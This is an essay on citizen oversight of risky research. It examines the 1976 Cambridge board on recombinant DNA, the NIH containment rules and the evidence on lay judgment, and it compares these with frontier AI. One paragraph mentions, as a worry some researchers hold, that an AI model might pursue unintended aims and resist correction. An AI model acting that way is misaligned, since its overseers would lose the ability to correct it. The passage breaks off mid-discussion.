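# Can Local Citizen Boards Oversee Risky Frontier Research?

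## Citizen boards, risky research and the meaning of oversight

A citizen review board is a group of residents whom a public authority asks to consider a question that specialists would otherwise settle among themselves. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts set one up to consider whether Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could go ahead with recombinant DNA experiments, in which researchers join DNA from different sources and usually put it into living cells. Biologists disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. The board let the research proceed under extra precautions. Research institutions later added community members to their own biosafety committees, and some cities began to review laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Citizen boards might now also be used for artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build systems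 whose hazards are in dispute. To judge any of these bodies, a reader needs to know something about the 1976 dispute and have a clear idea of what counts as oversight.

### Splicing genes

In the early 1970s biologists found a practical way to move genes, the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, between species that never breed with one another. The biochemist Singer (1977) described the procedure in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. A researcher starts with a vector, a small DNA molecule that can copy itself inside a cell, usually a plasmid (a loop of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome) or the DNA of a virus. An enzyme cuts the vector open. Enzymes also cut up DNA from another organism, often leaving "sticky" ends that pair with the ends of the vector, and another enzyme seals the joints. The researcher puts the combined DNA into a host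 cell, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. Researchers had already put toad and fruit-fly genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* by the time the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, reviewed the field in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

*E. coli* was the obvious host because biologists had studied it for decades, but it was also worrying because many strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Singer wrote that the laboratory strain, K-12, does not normally settle in the bowel but survives the trip through it, and might transfer its foreign DNA to a resident strain on the way.

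The first alarm over recombinant DNA concerned a single experiment. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, describes it in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and shelved the *E. coli* step.

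By 1973 the list of worries had grown, and Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven. Bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics and pass it on. A bacterium making an animal protein might set off an immune reaction that left people chronically ill. In a "shotgun" experiment, where the researcher cuts up an organism's entire DNA and copies the pieces, nobody would know beforehand what a given piece did.

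All of this was conjecture. NIH knew of no hazardous agent that the technique had produced, and its staff gave a reason to expect altered bacteria to die out. Foreign genes are usually a burden, so bacteria that carry them should lose out to ordinary ones. In the staff's example, an altered strain starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than the natural strain. It falls to one cell in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days if the bacteria divide hourly. NIH also pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that a gene for antibiotic resistance can help a bacterium survive.

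### The pause, Asilomar and the federal rules

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco told a meeting in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made splicing DNA much easier. Participants who were still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which put Berg in charge of a committee. Its members and a few colleagues replied in a letter published in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The letter asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the power to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The signatories, who included Boyer, conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They were asking their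 own laboratories to stop too. They could not enforce the request, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Sixteen were journalists, four were lawyers, and nearly all the rest were molecular biologists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

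Dworkin (1978), one of the lawyers, gave an unflattering eyewitness account in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. Those running the sessions ignored most questions about public policy, or ruled them out of order, until the third evening. The next morning the participants received a 2,500-word statement at 8:30 and adopted it before lunch. Four or five people voted against it, according to the counts Fredrickson collected. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists should not decide such things without the public, but the conference never formally discussed it. The historian Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed the public debate mostly to laboratory safety. That debate went back to the 1960s and had included cloning and the redesign of human beings.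 Anyone who took up the matter afterwards, lay or expert, inherited the specialists' narrower question, which was mainly how to do the research and much less whether to do it.

NIH turned the outline into detailed rules, the NIH Guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on June 23, 1976. In its press release, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar terms. At first they bound only NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but other federal agencies soon agreed to hold their grantees to the same rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the rules were still not law. An agency could enforce them only on people who took federal money, so a company spending its own funds was free to ignore them.

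The Guidelines centre on two scales of containment, the measures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4, levels that NIH later labelled BL1 to BL4, as in its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994). At P1, researchers worked on open benches, the public could walk in, and NIH still tolerated drawing liquids into a pipette by mouth. At P2, NIH banned this and limited entry during experiments. A P3 laboratory had airlocks or double doors and air flowing inward, and researchers opened vessels only inside ventilated safety cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a sealed unit or a separate building, of the kind used for the deadliest microbes. Staff there worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets and showered on the way out.

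The second scale, biological containment, came largely out of Asilomar, where the British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using hosts too weak to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with vectors that do not spread easily. EK2 systems carried deliberate defects, such as a need for unusual nutrients or a sensitivity to bile, and laboratory tests had to show that the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside special conditions. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the same weakness in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

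Each experiment needed a level on both scales. These are the pairings that Singer gives for shotgun experiments in *E. coli*:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

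Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in a human body. Researchers could also trade one kind of safeguard for another. If bird DNA was 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes, the requirement fell one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

The table looks more exact than it is. Nobody had measured these risks, so NIH's advisers ranked the experiments by informed guesswork and deliberately set the levels high, expecting to lower them as evidence came in. NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after a series of scientific workshops had concluded that the worst fears would not come true.

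The newer case is frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Developers train a very large neural network on huge amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They discover much of what a new model can do only by testing it once it is built, and the tests can miss things. That is one reason some researchers, including people who build these systems, call the research risky. They worry that a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a pathogen, or that it could pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. Other researchers think some of these fears are overblown. As in 1974, skilled people are making something whose properties they cannot fully predict, and they disagree about how bad a mistake could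 be. One difference is that a trained model is a computer file, so a user on another continent can run it without going near the laboratory.

### Lay, local, oversight

A lay person here is anyone who does not work in the field under review, however well educated. A nurse, an engineer and a judge are all lay people on the subject of gene splicing. A lay board is a review body with a majority of lay members, a definition that includes some bodies not usually thought of as citizen boards. When Fredrickson wanted outside views on the draft Guidelines in February 1976, he revived a dormant advisory committee and gave it twenty members. By Peterson's account, only four of them were scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included a federal judge, two ethicists and two college students. The committee was therefore a lay body, though it was national and could only advise him.

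A board is local if a town, city or county appoints it and its members live there. This definition doesn't depend on where the research could do harm, so a local board may well review work that endangers people far away, or only the staff.

Oversight means examining particular pieces of work and having the power to change them, attach conditions to them or stop them. Three other activities are also often called oversight.

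Consultation is the mildest form of public involvement, in which an official asks for views but keeps the decision. NIH took public comments on its draft environmental statement until October 18, 1976, nearly four months after the Guidelines had come into force. It had a respectable reason for not waiting, since delaying the rules would have made an escape more likely and it could still revise them, but commenting did not give the public oversight.

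Advice is a reasoned recommendation that the recipient may decline. Dworkin stresses that the Asilomar statement was only advice in the United States and had no legal standing abroad. Advice can still be very influential, since NIH's advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules within a day of the conference. But that influence came from NIH's control over grants, and NIH could have rejected the statement.

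In public relations, an organisation explains itself to win acceptance after everything has been decided. A guided tour of a finished P3 laboratory is public relations unless a visitor's objection could still change the laboratory.

### Five tests

A board needs more than formal power to provide meaningful oversight. A board that can halt any experiment in town achieves little if nobody tells it about the experiments. Five questions help identify what else a board needs.

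1. Information: does the board see what it needs to see? Under the 1976 Guidelines each research institution had to set up its own biohazards committee, which was to keep minutes and open them to the public. A neighbour who read them would learn what the committee had chosen to write down, which might be plenty or next to nothing.

2. Competence: can the board judge what it sees, with whatever expert help it can get? Specialists can fall short here as well. At Asilomar the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked the panel that had drafted the most elaborate restrictions which of its members had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. Rather sheepishly, in Fredrickson's telling, they admitted to too little experience.

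3. Authority: can the board change what happens? Law is the usual means. Money is another, and sometimes respect is enough, as it was for the scientists who called the 1974 pause. Respect wears off quickly, however. James Watson, who had signed the letter, was demanding an end to the pause seven months later.

4. Independence: is the judgment the board's own? NIH was writing safety rules for research that it also paid for and wanted to see flourish. The familiar way to fail this test is capture, the steady bending of a reviewer's decisions toward the interests of those it reviews. A board whose members a mayor has picked to say no fails it too.

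5. Reach: does the board's jurisdiction cover both the work and the people whom the work could harm? The Guidelines followed NIH's money to universities across the country and stopped at the door of a private company across the street. A city ordinance can cover the university and the company alike, but it ends at the city line, which would not hold up a bacterium.

The answers come in degrees, and a good result on one test does not make up for a zero on another.

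### Three invented boards

A board's effect on research shows in the difference between what applicants first proposed and what they finally got permission to do, which a count of approvals does not capture. Suppose one board reviews a hundred proposals and approves them all. Its members read the full plans, hire their own microbiologist and keep applicants in the room for hours. Thirty applicants raise their containment level before the vote because they expect the board to refuse them otherwise. A board in the next town meets over lunch and also approves all hundred of its proposals.

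A lower approval rate would be no easier to interpret. Suppose five of the hundred proposals are truly dangerous. A board would approve 95 percent if it refused exactly those five, if it refused five harmless proposals instead, or if it refused five at random, which would stop an average of 0.25 dangerous proposals.

The second invented board refuses twenty proposals, and all twenty later turn out to have been harmless. The board may have failed. If its members turned down routine work with plant DNA because the word "recombinant" frightened them, they had authority but lacked competence. But suppose that in 1976 they refused shotgun experiments with primate DNA until someone had tested the weakened host in animals. The reassuring workshops were not held until 1977 and 1978, so the board could not have used their evidence, and the biologists who stopped their own work in 1974 had no better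 grounds. A refusal counts against such a board if it was unreasonable at the time, or if the board would not reconsider it once the evidence had changed. The lost research is a real loss whether or not the refusal was reasonable, and weighing it is a major part of the board's job.

The third board is the most frustrating to sit on. Its members are well informed, capable and independent. They recommend that a university keep a new laboratory closed until engineers repair the ventilation, but the university opens it on schedule. If an accident follows, the members' correct advice will not have made the neighbours any safer. Over several years this board might endorse only 60 percent of the projects it reviews and so appear strict, even though all of them go ahead.

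## The Cambridge citizens' board of 1976

The Cambridge review board began with a plan to rebuild two rooms at Harvard as a P3 laboratory. In early 1976 the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne wanted the laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, and NIH had put up $500,000 for it, according to Leber (2025) in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a study of how historians recorded the dispute. City permitting rules required Harvard to hold a public meeting first. The university advertised the meeting in the classified notices of the *Cambridge Chronicle* as a discussion of plans to "renovate" space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology rules around Boston, that the notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone attended the meeting.

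The opposition started among Ptashne's colleagues. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if Harvard built the laboratory. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might catch an infection, and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also opposed the plan. Some of the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch when a university committee on controversial research took up the matter. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

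Two officials tried to play the matter down in that article, without much success. The city manager saw no need for the city to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue about the laboratory, a claim that was hard to reconcile with Hubbard's question. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge. He said people came to Harvard from all over, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". This was not reassuring, though Branton had a point that a city could address only a small part of the danger.

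### The case against the laboratory

The Asilomar conference had never formally discussed Science for the People's open letter, but the group found a more receptive audience in Cambridge. In the spring its MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of an occupational health service. Members also warned that exhaust from Harvard's laboratory would blow towards a day-care centre.

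The Boston group made its full argument in a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' hearings volume *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). The group argued that if an experiment endangers only the people doing it, safety procedures that satisfy them are enough, but if it endangers everyone nearby, the public has to make the decision and has to stand to gain something.

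The group then argued that the public would not benefit. It said antibiotics were expensive because of advertising, packaging and profit, so a cheaper way of making them would not help patients much. It also said that most diabetics did well on insulin from pigs and cattle, that most cancers came from chemicals in the environment, and that prevention would do more good than a cure.

The group's last argument was that a country can stop using nuclear technology but could not stop an escaped bacterium, which would keep multiplying and which nobody could track. The group wanted a host other than *E. coli*, a few isolated laboratories with maximum containment, and a delay until the country had a political body through which the public could take part in the decision.

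The forecast about benefits was wrong, since the technique went on to transform medicine and farming. The argument about irreversibility was much stronger, and the argument about who should decide did not depend on either. Supporters of the research mostly responded by discussing benefits and safety. Berg (1976), who had organised the 1974 pause, wrote to the mayor and council on July 2 that recombinant DNA would revolutionise basic biology and in time help medicine. Supporters could also point to the safety system in the new NIH Guidelines, which combined closed rooms with weakened bacteria.

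### Two hearings and a vote

Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the laboratory after one of his secretaries noticed the *Phoenix* story. He knew no molecular biology, but he had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler thinks he was more than a showman. Vellucci's voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, close to where they worked, and he strongly suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

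The council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH issued the Guidelines. School pupils sang "This Land Is Your Land", and the Harvard scientist Walter Gilbert remembered a City Hall official dressed as the American flag, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Residents picketed outside with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Footage in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, are laypeople.

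Some of Vellucci's questions were good. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in nearby Brookline, how he would feel if the work were done there, and the dean conceded that he would sympathise with Vellucci's position. When a biochemist offered assurances about safety, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. He said the university had just admitted putting chemicals into the sewers, which overflowed into the Charles.

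Other exchanges resolved nothing. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, recounted on the fiftieth anniversary that questioners asked whether the risk was zero and were dissatisfied when the scientists answered in probabilities. Councillor Saundra Graham said scientists must be deeply divided if politicians "known to make crazy decisions" now had to settle a scientific question.

Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an essay from the group's magazine, contains a complaint that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, for and against, at both hearings. If that is right, Harvard, which was under examination, chose its own critics. Hubbard and the biologist Jonathan King, both real opponents, did still testify.

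After the second hearing, on July 7, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium and asked for a review board. Accounts differ on what the moratorium covered. Scheffler, Leber and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describe a halt to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. Science for the People, writing within weeks of the vote, described a "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only.

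The narrower version is almost certainly correct. Science for the People wanted all such work stopped and complained bitterly that lower-level experiments were continuing at Harvard and MIT, which it had no reason to invent. The board's instructions, which the city manager wrote a month later, also concerned only P3 work. The group's complaint had some merit. The grading of experiments relied on judgments about which organisms were "higher" or "lower" rather than on measurements of risk, so the permitted work might have been just as dangerous, and researchers were doing it with far fewer physical barriers.

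Accounts also differ on how long the moratorium lasted. Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the council voted unanimously to extend it by three months. In January 1977 the council added another 30 days, bringing the total to about seven months. Writers who give six months have left out this last extension.

Scientists used the time to campaign, setting up counters in the street, debating on the radio and showing council representatives round their laboratories. Opponents campaigned too, and one residents' committee told the *Chronicle* that a nuclear accident would at least be quick. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that the scientists' willingness to hold off had backfired. He admired it, but many of his neighbours took it as an admission of guilt.

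### Choosing the members

The city manager picked the board. In a letter to the council on August 6, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two designs that people had urged on him. The first was a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but he expected the two camps to take fixed positions and spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. The second was a panel of biologists and geneticists, who would approach a complex matter scientifically. But the question had come to the city only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and Sullivan thought it would be "extremely difficult" to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also mentioned the trouble that could arise when scientists control experiments they have an interest in.

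Sullivan knowingly traded expertise for independence. He contacted Cambridge residents "from different walks of life" and different parts of the city, and nine agreed to serve. He did not discuss a third possibility, bringing in bacteriologists or epidemiologists from another city who had no stake in the laboratory.

| Member | Occupation or public role |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale (chair) | Physician; the city's Commissioner of Health and Hospitals |
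| Daniel Hayes (vice-chair) | Businessman; former mayor and city councillor |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee; director of a family and children's charity |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to the board of directors of a Catholic hospital |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of an urban, social and environmental policy programme at Tufts University |
| William Le Messurier | Structural engineer |
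| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor; former chair of the health and hospitals committee |
| John Brusch | Physician specialising in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |

Nobody on the list did laboratory research, so this was a lay board, but it was far from a random sample of Cambridge. Two members had sat on the city council, and four worked in medicine, nursing or hospital administration. Brusch treated infections for a living, which was closer to the hazard than most molecular biologists' experience. Krimsky was the obvious exception to Sullivan's rule against partisans, since Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People.

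Sullivan appointed Comunale, the Commissioner of Health and Hospitals, to chair the board, even though its job was to advise the commissioner. Comunale does not seem to have remained chairman. By January 1977 the board had eight members and Hayes was its chairman, according to *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report for the *Harvard Crimson*. The city had an acting health commissioner by then. Most likely, Sullivan appointed nine people, Comunale dropped out, and the other eight finished the work. Cambridge Day's figure of seven matches neither Sullivan's list nor Dalton's count and is probably a mistake.

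### What the board could ask and do

Sullivan gave the members the narrow question of whether P3 research on recombinant DNA in Cambridge might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". To answer it, they were to review the NIH director's decision to release the Guidelines, methods of physical and biological containment, ways of checking that laboratories followed the rules, and plans for accidents such as fires.

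The board could hire scientific consultants and clerical help if Sullivan approved. It could take questions from residents and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and reports from their biohazards committees, but the universities did not have to answer. Sullivan also asked the universities to invite the health commissioner to every meeting of their biohazards committees, send him the minutes and local safety rules, and submit a yearly summary of the committees' work.

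The board could not approve or stop an experiment. It could only write a report for the commissioner, and the council would decide what to do about it. But P3 work was on hold while the board deliberated, which gave it more influence than its formal powers suggest. The universities needed it to finish and to recommend that the work go ahead, so they had good reason to turn up and answer questions.

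### Four months of testimony

The members met twice a week for about four months, according to *Cambridge Day*. The *Crimson* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The two accounts are consistent, since together they imply roughly 35 meetings of three hours each. Testimony averaged about two hours per witness, enough time for follow-up questions when an answer was unclear.

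Members visited laboratories as well as hearing witnesses. The visits came before the decision, so an objection could still have counted.

On November 23 the board held a mock trial in which the two camps argued their cases and the residents sat as the jury. Sullivan had kept advocates off the board so that they would not lobby the neutral members. At the trial they appeared as witnesses, and each side had to argue in front of opponents who knew the science well enough to catch its mistakes. Krimsky's 1978 article about the board in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was titled "A citizen court in the recombinant DNA debate". According to Cambridge Day, the supporters of the research made the more polished argument, and the existing data supported them.

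The members also borrowed their standard of proof from the criminal courts. They wanted to know that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". The standard that protects the accused in a criminal trial here protected the residents, and the burden of proof fell on Harvard and MIT. Read strictly, it would have ruled out approval, because nobody could prove that an untried organism was harmless. The board approved the research anyway. Perhaps the members read "reasonable" generously. More probably, they thought that NIH's rules left some reasonable doubts and that a few extra precautions would deal with them. The report's structure fits this second explanation.

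The members wrote that the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering were beyond the scope of their charge. This excluded much of what Science for the People cared about, including whether anyone should cross the barriers between species and whether the promised benefits were real. The limit came from Sullivan's instructions, which kept to the question of laboratory safety that Asilomar had marked out. But the members agreed with the critics about who should decide, writing that risks and benefits should not be weighed within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

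They also wrote about their own independence. They thought a panel of scientists would have sympathized with colleagues who stood to lose grants or staff if the city banned the work. They called this the "empathy factor" and said it was "never an issue in the deliberations". This claim deserves some caution because it is the board's account of itself, and no outsider was assessing the deliberations as they happened.

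Leber would apply the same caution to the whole story. Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, began collecting interviews and documents on recombinant DNA in 1975, and his team eventually interviewed 122 people. Later historians relied heavily on that collection, and Leber argues that it helped make the Cambridge dispute look larger and more revolutionary than it was. Krimsky sat on the board and then wrote one of the standard histories, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), which some reviewers called biased. The story is still retold, and in June 2026 actors restaged the first hearing in the same room, in a play called *No Recombination Without Representation*, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

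Leber's warning matters most for claims about the spirit of the deliberations and their influence elsewhere. The city's own documents from 1976 and 1977 record who sat on the board, what Sullivan asked it to do and which rules the city adopted, so the warning matters less for those facts.

### The rules

The board dated its report December 21, 1976, and the council received it on January 5, 1977. The board unanimously found that P3 research could go ahead in Cambridge if laboratories followed the NIH Guidelines and some additional rules. On February 7 the council made these requirements law in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The council credited six rules to the board's report and to the acting commissioner's report on it, though it may have adjusted the wording.

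The most important rule required every P3 experiment to use a host and vector that NIH had certified to at least EK2, the first grade of deliberately weakened bacteria. Under the Guidelines, researchers working with purified bird DNA could choose P2 with an EK2 host or P3 with an ordinary EK1 host. Cambridge ruled out the second option, so researchers could no longer use stricter laboratory containment to compensate for a hardier bacterium.

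The rule added nothing for P3 shotgun experiments with the DNA of birds and of mammals other than primates, because NIH already required EK2 for those. Hayes explained that board members thought NIH might move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and they wanted the weakened host to stay in place if it did. He called the rule "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher". He was optimistic about the trouble, because NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems by then.

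Hayes said that all the board's extra rules came from the reports of other groups that had studied recombinant DNA, and that this one came from the University of Michigan. A study there had proposed requiring EK2 hosts at every level from P1 to P4, but the university's regents limited this to P3 and P4 to save money. (Ann Arbor, the university's home, was also the first American city to try to regulate the research.) So the board's contribution was to choose from others' proposals what it thought Cambridge needed.

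Another rule required laboratories to check that their host strains were pure and to test the organisms they made for resistance to commonly used antibiotics, so they would at least find out if they had made a resistant strain. Resistance was one of the more concrete fears in the debate, and the weak point in NIH's reassurance that altered bacteria would die out.

The board also wanted institutions to look for escapes by trying to monitor whether the host organism, or any part of it, was surviving in laboratory workers, which meant examining the bacteria in the workers' intestines. This may be the cleverest item on the list. The case for *E. coli* K-12 rested on the belief that it passes through the gut without settling there, and the monitoring would test that belief on the people most likely to swallow some. It was also the least strict item. Institutions had to make every attempt "in good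 faith", within the limits of the available technology, so they could do rather little and still claim to have complied.

A companion rule required institutions to investigate fully any unusual illness among people working on recombinant DNA and report it in detail to the city's health commissioner. NIH enforced its Guidelines from Maryland through its grants, whereas this rule sent these reports to a local official responsible for the neighbours' health.

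Two rules required each institution to write a manual of its procedures at all levels of containment and submit it to the city for review, and to train all laboratory staff in safety. The Guidelines made the scientist in charge of each project responsible for safety, but Science for the People had complained that these scientists often neither enforced nor taught the rules. The board moved part of that responsibility to the institution and had someone outside the institution review its manual.

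The last of the six changed the biohazards committees that NIH already required inside the universities. The citizens' board wanted each committee to include members from a variety of disciplines, a technicians' representative, and at least one community member with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve. Science for the People had asked for safety committees that included students, technicians, custodians, dishwashers and secretaries, so the technicians' seat gave the critics a small part of what they wanted.

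The ordinance went further in places. It created the permanent city committee now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and it banned any experiment for which NIH required more than P3 with EK2, which ruled out most shotgun experiments with primate DNA. The council credited six of the board's recommendations by number, but the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* counted eight behind the law and also attributed the ban to the board.

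The rules did not meet the critics' main demand, because recombinant DNA work would continue in a crowded city, in *E. coli*, in P3 laboratories. But four of the six rules dealt with laboratory workers, through training, a committee seat, monitoring or the reporting of illness. These issues were close to the grievances reported in the MIT chapter's survey that spring, and they had received much less attention at City Hall than talk of monsters.

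### How the two camps took it

Both supporters and opponents of the research praised the board on the night of January 5. Wald still opposed the research, but he told Dalton that the members had done a "highly successful job educating" themselves and had shown sober judgment. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Such praise from the losing side is unusual, and Wald apparently thought he had received a fair hearing.

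Meselson's one reservation was the EK2 rule. He thought the board's precautions would have been adequate for P4 experiments and were therefore excessive for P3, and he doubted that any of the other twelve sites with NIH funding had such a requirement. At least one university did, if Hayes was right about the Michigan regents. After the rules became law, David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that Cambridge had forbidden work that NIH allowed.

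Vellucci thanked the board and hoped that the Nobel committee would not overlook Cambridge, but he was unhappy that the moratorium was extended by only 30 days when he had wanted another 90. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA* reported that he was still promising to vote against the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council considered 17 proposed amendments to the ordinance and passed all but three. The final vote on February 7 was nine to nothing, with Vellucci voting alongside the other members.

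The 30-day extension held up MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready. It made no difference to Harvard, whose P3 rooms would not be finished until May or June, according to Richard Leahy, an associate dean. Construction evidently ran late. By the time it was done, Leber writes, NIH had relaxed the Guidelines enough that Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory, and nobody used the new laboratory for P3 work.

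## Whether people outside a field can judge its risks

George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about recombinant DNA, but both thought the Cambridge review board had studied the issue properly. Their approval is good evidence that the board's members listened carefully, but weaker evidence that they judged the danger correctly, because a conscientious group can still get the biology wrong.

Judging a risk takes at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others. The first is finding facts, such as how long *E. coli* K-12 survives in the gut. The second is deciding which experts to believe, and how far, on a question one could not answer alone. The third is deciding what risk is acceptable, including who should have to bear it and for what benefit. Biologists are clearly better than outsiders at finding facts about bacteria. They may be worse at judging how far to trust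 their own colleagues, and a biology degree doesn't obviously help in deciding what risks people nearby should have to accept.

### The argument for lay review

The case for letting lay people decide has four steps.

1. A decision to permit risky research needs an estimate of what could go wrong, and a judgment about whether the people exposed should have to accept it.
2. The judgment about acceptability is not technical, so specialists have no special authority over it.
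3. Lay people can learn enough about the estimate from a hearing in which informed opponents contest it.
4. Lay people can therefore make the whole decision.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that lay people are able to decide, not whether someone else would decide better.

The usual objection to step 1 is that estimates can't be separated from values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. NIH's advisers had made many such decisions when they deliberately set containment levels high. So the Cambridge board could not get a neutral estimate from the biologists and then add the city's values, because the biologists' estimates already reflected their own values.

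This is right, but it is a stronger objection to leaving everything to specialists, who have been making social choices for everybody else. It also makes a lay board's job harder, since members have to ask how the experts arrived at their estimate. Some of the Cambridge members apparently did. In comments printed with Park and Thacher's essay *Dealing With Experts* (1977), Sheldon Krimsky wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

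The best evidence for step 2 comes from the lawyer Dworkin, who told the scientists at Asilomar that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it shocked the scientists, and some thought he opposed the research. The scientists were themselves lay people outside biology. Dworkin concluded that scientific information is relevant to decisions about such research but does not control them.

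People may be bad at deciding which risks to accept, for reasons unrelated to their values. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, the economist Viscusi gave a series of accident scenarios to almost 500 citizens eligible for jury service. They misapplied the rules of negligence, and their errors were largest when the probability was low and the possible loss was great, which is a fair description of recombinant DNA in 1976. They also penalised companies for comparing the cost of a precaution with the reduction in risk. State judges made fewer mistakes and were less inclined to demand zero risk, a demand some of the questioners at Cambridge City Hall had made.

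Part of this may be a difference in values. Someone can dislike seeing a company put a price on an injury without having miscalculated anything. But misjudging a small probability is a mistake whatever one's values are, and judges make it too. The almost 100 judges in Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* avoided many of the jurors' errors but still made systematic errors about small chances of large losses. Viscusi proposed giving judges the help of expert risk analysts, and a lay board could hire one too.

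Step 2 also has a gap that experiments can't resolve. If specialists have no special authority to decide what risk is acceptable, it doesn't follow that nine residents picked by a city manager do. Elected councillors have a better claim to that authority, and in Cambridge they took the final vote.

### Juries as a test

No study has put the same laboratory dispute to many citizen boards, so the best large body of evidence about lay judgment comes from the criminal courts. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) used questionnaires from felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Before each verdict, the judge recorded how he or she would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 75 percent of 318 trials, counting deadlocked juries as half convictions and half acquittals. An earlier study of 3,576 trials in the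 1950s found 78 percent agreement.

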